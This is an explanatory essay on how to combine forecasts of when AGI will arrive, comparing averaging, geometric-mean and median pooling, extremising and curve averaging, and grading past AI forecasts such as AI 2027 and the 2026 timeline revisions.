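Forecasts can be combined by averaging the probabilities, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or by taking the median. The two averages can also use performance weights, which add up to 1 and are larger for people with better records. If person i has weight wᵢ and gives a probability pᵢ, with corresponding odds oᵢ, the weighted average is the sum of each wᵢ × pᵢ, and the weighted geometric mean is the product of each oᵢ raised to the power wᵢ. Extremising pushes the pooled probability away from one half by replacing the pooled odds o with o^a, where a is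 greater than 1.

Suppose that two forecasters give AGI by some date an 80% and a 50% chance, and that a third is more sceptical:

| Third forecast | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 14% | 50% |

The average is almost the same whether the sceptic's forecast is 10% or 0.1%, and it can't fall below 43% however low that forecast is. With the geometric mean of odds, each tenfold cut in the sceptic's odds divides the pooled odds by about 2.2. A forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the others forecast.

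Whether the average or the geometric mean works better depends on why the sceptic nearly rules the date out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Averaging their forecasts gives the third bed only a 50% chance. The geometric mean gives it about 95%, which is much closer to the right answer because each expert's near-zero forecast reflects something the other didn't know.

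*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposite case. It considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 5.5%, the average of the two. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 1% chance probably has no direct evidence that rules it out. The 1% usually expresses confidence in a theory, for example that present methods lack some necessary skill, and the theory could be wrong. People's very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded, so a rule that treats the difference between 1% and 0.1% as important may be responding to noise. But if the sceptic has inside knowledge, such as that a developer has cancelled an order for chips, averaging the probabilities discards most of that information.

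### The formal case for each rule

Linear pooling has two attractive properties. If everyone gives an outcome the same probability, the pooled probability is the same too. The pooled probability of an outcome also depends only on the probabilities people gave to that outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites a proof from 1980 that no other rule has both properties.

Logarithmic pooling lacks the second property when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from the thesis, one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool gives the first outcome 75%. If the experts had combined the other two outcomes into one, the pool would have given the first outcome 68%. So if the three outcomes are AGI arriving before 2030, in the 2030s, or later, the pooled chance of AGI before 2030 depends on whether the experts treat the last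 two outcomes separately or as one.

In return, logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian, meaning that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose the forecasts are again 80%, 50% and 10%, and a new test result is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by the date in question as if it won't. Doubling each person's odds and then taking the geometric mean gives 60%, as does doubling the odds of the pooled 43%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 58% if the update comes first and 64% if the pooling does. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, among rules of a fairly general form, only logarithmic pools whose weights add up to 1 have this property.

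A defender of averaging can reasonably say that the mistake was to keep equal weights after the test result came in. The person at 80% thought the result more likely than the person at 10% did, and so deserves some credit when it happens. Weighting each updated forecast in proportion to the probability that person had given the result produces exactly 64%.

A more serious defect of the average is underconfidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites two studies showing that linear pools are, on average, not extreme enough. According to Neyman's thesis, the logarithmic pool typically does better than the average on real questions, though the average often beats more elaborate rules because those overfit past data.

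The median is hard for a few careless or mischievous forecasters to move. But it uses almost no information from forecasts other than the middle one, as the table above shows, and medians for different outcomes may not add up to 100%. If three people assign probabilities of 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60 to AGI arriving before 2030, in the 2030s and later, the median for each period is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%.

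Weighting people's forecasts by their past performance makes sense if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Giving half the weight to the person at 80% and a quarter to each of the other two raises the average from 47% to 55%. But past records don't separate people who expect AGI early from people who expect it late, which is also a problem for Cooke's method, so the weights would make little difference or would reflect luck.

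### Averaging dates and averaging curves

An AGI forecast is usually a curve showing the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date, and there are two ways to average such curves. Vertical averaging takes the mean of the probabilities that people give to AGI by a chosen date. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of the dates at which people's curves reach a chosen probability, such as 50%. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) compares the two methods on a pair of bell curves with different centres, where vertical averaging produces two humps and horizontal averaging produces one hump in between.

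Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of two years. Averaging their probabilities (vertical averaging) and averaging their quantiles (horizontal averaging) both give a median of 2040. But the vertical average has an 80% interval from 2028 to 2052, while the horizontal average has one from 2037 to 2043, a period in which both forecasters think AGI is very unlikely to arrive.

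Horizontal and vertical averaging in general give the same mean, but *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that the horizontal average never has the larger variance, which can be an advantage. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, a 2017 study found that horizontal averaging did better than both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. If forecasters are all estimating the same thing, but errors shift their whole curves earlier or later, averaging the dates cancels some of those errors. However, AGI forecasters often disagree about how the world works, and then vertical averaging is safer because it keeps both possibilities.

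In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The last two rows pool them:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
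| Average date | March 2027 | December 2028 | May 2050 |
| Middle date | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The three 10th percentiles are within five months of each other and the medians within 26 months, but the 90th percentiles span 40 years. In the late tail, a small change in probability makes a large change in the date. If Lifland moved his 90th percentile from 2070 to 2100, he would probably shift only two or three percentage points of probability, but the average 90th percentile would move ten years later. The average median would not change. In a vertical average, the same revision would lower the pooled curve by about one percentage point at most.

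The choice of method makes almost no difference to the medians. With straight lines drawn between the published percentiles, the vertical average also reaches 50% in about December 2028. The pooling rules also give fairly similar results. By January 2030, Kokotajlo's curve is at about 86%, Lifland's at 50% and Halstead's at 60%. Their average is 65%, the geometric mean of their odds gives 68% and their median is 60%. None of the three forecasts is close to 0% or 100% at that date, so the sceptic's problem doesn't arise.

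Forecasts are harder to combine when some forecasters think AGI may never arrive. Any chance of "never" makes the mean date infinite, and a large enough chance leaves some percentiles undefined. A forecaster who gives "never" a 15% chance has no 90th percentile to average with other people's, even if all of the others say 2035. A forecaster who gives "never" more than a 50% chance has no median either. Vertical averaging works in both cases, because a curve that levels off at 85% still has a value at every date. Averaging that curve with two others that reach 100% gives a pooled curve that levels off at 95%.

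### Forecasters who share evidence

Three forecasts are worth less than three if the people behind them have read the same papers. If everyone's typical error is the same, the earlier formula for the error of an average implies that n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ are as informative as

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that as n grows this approaches 1/ρ, which limits what any number of experts can add. If ρ is 0.8, three forecasters are worth 1.15 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.25.

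Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead plausibly have a correlation that high. They work together, use the same model and publish in the same post. Kokotajlo also lengthened one of his inputs partly out of deference to Lifland. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) studies this situation, in which experts see some of each other's forecasts before they report their own. If three people start with independent forecasts and two of them move halfway towards the third, a plain average of the reported forecasts gives the third person's original forecast two-thirds of the weight and the others a sixth each. That average is only as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts. Readers can't tell from the reported numbers that this has happened.

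Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in November 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, their revised forecasts are all wrong in the same direction, and pooling them can't correct the error.

Correlation between forecasters' errors also affects whether a few skilled forecasters are more accurate than many ordinary ones. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* uses data from the forecasting platform Metaculus to compare small groups of its most accurate users with everyone else. In theory, if errors are independent, the average of 100 ordinary forecasts with a typical error of 10 years will be off by about 1.0 year, while the average of 5 better forecasts with a typical error of 8 years will be off by about 3.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the larger group's average will be off by about 7.1 years and the smaller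 group's by about 6.2.

### When to extremise

Extremising corrects for evidence that forecasters don't share. In an example from Neyman's thesis, two experts forecast the next toss of a coin whose bias could be anything. Each has seen one toss come up heads, so each gives heads a probability of two-thirds. Two-thirds is also the right pooled forecast if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses it is three-quarters, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Neither kind of averaging can produce a number higher than the highest individual forecast.

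*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes two experts whose estimates each add a private piece of information to a shared one. Averaging the estimates keeps all of the shared piece but only half of each private one. Extremising the average restores some of the lost private information, so the right amount of extremising depends on how much of the experts' information was private.

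In a simple model where people's evidence is normally distributed on the log-odds scale, and they all start from 50%, the best exponent a is the effective number of forecasters from the formula above. Suppose that ten people's forecasts pool to 70%:

| Correlation | Exponent | Extremised probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 72% |

The same ten forecasts could justify near-certainty or almost no adjustment. Where thousands of similar questions have been settled, a researcher can find the exponent that would have worked best. Neyman's thesis cites a study in which an exponent of 2 performed well on real questions. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a closely related pooling rule, extremising slightly is more likely to help than to hurt, but also that extremising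 doesn't always help. No settled questions about AGI exist for fitting the exponent, and the forecasters rely on much the same public data, so a large exponent borrowed from questions about elections would be hard to defend.

Extremising also depends on a starting probability, because it should push a forecast away from what people would have believed without their evidence. This starting probability is set at 50% only by convention, and there is no agreed value for AGI by a given date. In the first example, the pooled forecast was 43%. If the starting probability was 50%, the forecasts were weak evidence against AGI by that date, and extremising with an exponent of 2 lowers the probability to 37%. If it was 10%, they were strong evidence for AGI by then, and the same exponent raises the probability to 84%.

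Applying the correction to a whole curve makes the forecast look far more precise, although it adds no information. Squaring the odds at every date leaves the median unchanged but turns a 10% chance into 1.2% and a 90% chance into 98.8%, so an 80% interval becomes a 98% interval.

### Pooling people and pooling models

The argument for averaging probabilities is strongest for models that rest on incompatible assumptions. If a forecaster gives model m a probability wₘ of being the right one, then

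**P(AGI by t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + …**

follows from the rules of probability. A geometric mean would be wrong here, because it would let one bad model with a near-zero forecast overrule the good ones. People are different, since a thoughtful person's forecast already takes several models into account. Two such people may hold different pieces of evidence, and that is the case for pooling their odds.

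The AI Futures Project used a weighted mixture of this kind in August 2026. Each author weighted three anchors (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue) and gave uplift the most weight. They preferred uplift because it has a clearer threshold and because they expected it to follow a steadier trend than time horizons. They gave time horizons some weight because they are easier to measure. Revenue had the disadvantage of being a less direct measure of coding ability.

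Suppose a forecaster mixes three methods, with weights of 50% on uplift, 30% on time horizons and 20% on revenue. If the methods give chances of 60%, 50% and 20%, respectively, for an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, the mixture gives 49%. If the time-horizon method instead gave 1%, because no finite horizon seemed enough, the mixture would give about 34%.

Forecasters can also use mixtures within a single model. Halstead thought the group's model could make the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI too long, since it leaves out the automation of chip research and production. For each simulation, he randomly set the period's maximum length to two years, five years, ten years or no limit, which amounts to averaging four models with a weight of 25% each.

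Because the three anchors gave similar dates, Kokotajlo then made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. A mixture does not add confidence when forecasts agree. His adjustment is a form of extremising, and it makes sense only to the extent that the methods could have disagreed. They use different trends, but Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three, and all three use the same model of how compute and research grow. Their agreement therefore supports little more than a slight adjustment.

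### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus collects forecasts from thousands of volunteers and scores them when the answer is known. Its Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has also published a Metaculus Prediction, which weights people by past performance and extremises the result. Unlike traders in a prediction market, Metaculus users can't put money behind a strong opinion. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who objects that somebody making things up counts as much as an expert. The post also mentions that taking the median on the principle of "one user, one vote" mostly shuts out absurd answers.

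Its main AGI question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
- average at least 90% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject
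- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The community's median has moved back and forth:

| Date of reading | Median |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |

About 1,800 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast by the March 2026 reading, nearly eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. The late October reading put the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. Metaculus leaves the top of the range open to allow for "never". The February 2025 reading put 1.7% of the probability after December 2199, which covers both "very late" and "never".

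Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* uses the Metaculus question and criteria in a play-money market. In April 2026 it gave 2036, about four years later than Metaculus. The two groups could still hold much the same view, because Metaculus reports a median and Manifold reports an expected date, which a long tail pulls later. The expected date is finite only because Manifold's range stops at 2100. The market is also so small that its estimate is weak evidence.

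The model car test on Metaculus requires robotics, but the definition of AGI as AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work does not. A system could therefore do every remote job in the economy without resolving the Metaculus question. Dropping the robotics test could only make the forecast earlier. The other three tests, however, are much easier than doing every remote job, so the Metaculus date could be too early or too late for AGI defined by cognitive work.

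## How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can grade a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035 until that year, and perhaps not even then if people disagree about whether it has arrived. In the meantime, readers can check the forecaster's shorter-term predictions, the inputs behind the date, and how the forecaster revises the date as evidence comes in.

### Checking a forecast before its date

Anyone who expects AGI by a given date should have some idea of what AI will be able to do a year earlier. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the prediction as imprecise and lacking intermediate steps. The post gives its own account of what would have to happen first, and judges the prediction unlikely to come true.

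A forecast's inputs can prove wrong long before the date it gives for AGI. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast quantities that correspond to some inputs of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' answers imply that algorithms would improve 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year and that spending on training would grow 6% to 11% a year. But training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year, so if a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, spending must have nearly tripled annually.

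Even at the top of the superforecasters' ranges, effective compute would grow only about 50-fold in four years. At annual growth of 4.3-fold in compute and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, it grows about 28,000-fold. The superforecasters' low figures could still be right as averages over several decades, but only if growth nearly stops.

When someone has made many forecasts, researchers can measure calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

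**Brier score = average of (p − x)²**

The Brier score is the average of (p − x)² across a set of forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven of them happen, the score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10, or 0.21. Someone who gave all ten a 95% chance scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the other three scores 0.01.

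AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can measure how well calibrated forecasters are on that question. Researchers have to test them on shorter-term questions about AI and hope that skill on those carries over to forecasting AGI.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

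| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Mostly below Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Mostly below Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
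| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| AI company revenue, annualised | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The superforecasters' revenue figure covers OpenAI and Anthropic, while Todd's is for "frontier revenue", which may include other companies.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

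The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

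Todd traces his other misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one continued. He also misread low test scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be about to make much larger gains. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, around the end of 2025.

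Three of Todd's five questions are about tasks with answers a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best, so his evidence is narrower than the list suggests. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now. The misses also share a cause, because when AI progresses faster than expected, nearly every benchmark forecast is too low. If the errors on five questions have a correlation of 0.5, those questions provide less evidence than two independent ones.

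Todd counts three of his forecasts inside his stated ranges and two outside, both of which predicted slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts and superforecasters on its panel had also raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

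Other groups did better, even on one of the same tests. In the AI 2025 survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the LEAP panel forecast a lower score even for a year later. The survey's respondents probably followed AI benchmarks more closely than the panel did. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

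Older records are mixed too. Open Philanthropy studied a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and concluded that researchers had been about right overall, although AI began writing school essays earlier than they predicted and still couldn't fold laundry by the date they predicted. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI is therefore well supported for benchmarks in recent years, but much less so as a general rule.

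### Forecasts that came too soon

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent public predictions, five of which were due by August 2026. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true, and the other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. For 2025, Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

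The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It also counts a near miss the same as a bad one. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's code at 80%. Amodei's prediction was early by about a year at his own company, while radiologists were still at work five years after Hinton's date.

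Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made errors in both directions. Early in 2025 he thought AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by the summer, but GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

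Greenblatt also predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's level, that rate gives roughly 15 hours in November 2026, but METR estimated up to 27 hours for the best public models, on an updated set of tasks. By then he had revised his view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts only hours or days.

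### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might progress from mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027, with many numbers that others could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo grade these numbers with a pace multiplier. A simple version is

**pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took**

OpenAI was worth about $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario has a leading company reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so progress was 2 ÷ 6, or about a third, as fast as predicted. When a predicted level hasn't been reached yet, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best score was 74.5%, a gain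 of 2.5 points, so progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their aggregates over categories of predictions ranged from 58% to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

Suppose a scenario makes four predictions about data centres, all exactly on pace (a pace of 1), and one about how much AI speeds up research, with a pace of 0.2. The average pace is 0.84 over the five predictions but 0.6 over the two categories. Grouping predictions by category stops a topic from dominating just because the scenario makes many predictions about it, but somebody has to decide what counts as a category.

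The result for a single measure can also depend on what the authors count as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the authors' published graph, which contained an error.

Missing data limited the grading as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's since February 2025, which would put the largest run behind the scenario's projection. But they had "extremely wide uncertainty" because developers disclose so little.

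A July note raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise could come from changes to the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow, and compute predictions for late 2025. But revenue did run ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

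Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up, including that AI assistants would be able to order a meal but would struggle to attract users. Its predictions for mid-2026 did worse. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than the scenario's leading company. The largest numerical error was in a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI.

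The multiplier also gives a new forecast. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75% it would take until August 2027, and at 90% until March 2027. This calculation assumes a constant pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, their February estimate moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

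A pace below 100% doesn't mean that Kokotajlo's median was too early. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. If his median for automated coding was mid-2028, a pace of about 54% would match it, and AI has progressed faster than that on the graded measures.

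### The revisions of 2026

Over the year, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for the Automated Coder as follows:

| Forecast issued | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift, revenue and the grading of *AI 2027* |

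In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, both said that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

The April revision followed new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

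An increase from 1.5 hours to three work years (6,000 hours) requires about 12 doublings, which take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one work year cuts another 6 months. By this rough calculation, about three-quarters of the shift came from the growth rate, which METR's data support, and a quarter from a new judgement about the threshold. The group's full model gives earlier dates because it lets progress accelerate.

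In August Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's date, but moved it one month earlier because events seemed to be progressing at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That month the group's forecasts also stopped allowing for a deliberate slowdown, so any author who had previously allowed for one would give earlier dates even without new evidence about AI.

The November revision reversed part of the grading. In August, AI's effect on research speed was much further behind *AI 2027* than most other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the effect in early 2025. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures differ, but such a large change shows how uncertain the August estimate was.

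### What repeated revisions mean

A forecaster's probability should already take into account what they expect to learn. If E is some possible piece of evidence, then

**P(AGI by t) = P(E) × P(AGI by t | E) + P(not E) × P(AGI by t | not E)**

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and thinks next month's test results are equally likely to be good or bad. If good results would raise the probability to 60%, bad ones must lower it to 20%. A forecaster who expects to end up at 50% on average should say 50% today. Their revisions should therefore be unpredictable, at least to them.

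This applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, but the median arrival date can drift predictably. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year always has a median about 6.6 years away, so every year without AGI moves the median date one year later. Because this drift is toward later dates, it can't explain a series of moves to earlier ones.

An author of the AI Futures Project's model commented that forecasters' uncertainty about when AGI will arrive should shrink on average as data come in, but can grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the probability then spreads over more years.

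A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction may be taking in evidence too slowly, but Kokotajlo's revisions alone are weak evidence of such a bias. He moved his forecast earlier in April, August and November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. His previous revisions had also made the forecast later, from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out and then to late 2029, though for slightly different milestones.

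There is a better reason to suspect that he reacted too slowly in 2026. In August he assumed slower growth in coding uplift than the survey data implied, partly out of deference to his colleagues. The November evidence pointed to faster progress than any of them had forecast. Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, but a group whose members all defer to one another can respond more slowly than they would alone.

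Reversals suggest that forecasters can also overreact to news. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin recalls that many people had lengthened their timelines that autumn because GPT-5 disappointed them, although it was exactly on the existing capability trend. They had probably read too much into one release. If so, their later revisions partly corrected that mistake and partly reflected real news.

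A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update noted that Greenblatt now seemed to expect AGI sooner than he had at the start of 2025, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved only partway back to their original dates. Greenblatt admitted in the same discussion that his views weren't very stable.

People disagree about whether the November revisions were too large. Tom Davidson, who built the later version of Biological Anchors, took METR's report as strong evidence for earlier dates. He reasons in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI is speeding up research more than he had expected and that the effect is also growing faster, so full automation is closer and approaching more quickly.

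Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but thinks many people were correcting for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and offers evidence on the other side. Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with rivals on public tests, even though its reported results on automating research look weaker than METR's account of Anthropic. That would be surprising if AI assistance already decided who led the field. This is only indirect evidence about the pace at Anthropic, but a forecaster who changed their forecast a lot because of METR's report should adjust it at least a little in response to this.

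### Where the errors came from

The table lists the main errors visible so far.

| Forecast | Error | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors and its 2023 successor | Effective compute grew much faster than expected | Algorithms, and to a lesser extent longer training runs |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Growth in both main inputs far too low | Spending on compute, and algorithms |
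| *AI 2027* (2025) | Most measures behind the scenario, revenue ahead | Judgement, including of how much AI already helped researchers |
| LEAP panel and Todd (2025) | Benchmark scores too low | Judgement about whether the faster trend would last |
| Greenblatt (August 2025) | Time horizons too short | Judgement about the same trend |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Under 4% chance of the speed-up inferred from METR's report | AI's effect on research, for reasons still unclear |
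| Company leaders | Dates somewhat too early | Judgement |

Mistakes about compute and algorithms caused the largest errors in the forecasts from 2020 to 2023. Forecasters now have better data on both, and recent errors come mostly from misjudging which trend will continue and how much AI speeds up its own development.

Adjusting a model's forecast by judgement has a mixed record. In 2025 Lifland's model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he was glad he had, because 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected an even harder milestone to be reached in 2027. If he is right, the adjustment moved his forecast in the wrong direction, and even the model's date was too late.

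Nobody has been able to test a threshold yet, so none of the errors in the table come from one. When Kokotajlo changed his threshold from three years to one, he replaced one guess with another. If coding uplift follows his August estimates, it will reach his uplift threshold of 20 in May 2028. If a company still preferred to keep its software engineers at that point, that would show he had set the threshold too low.
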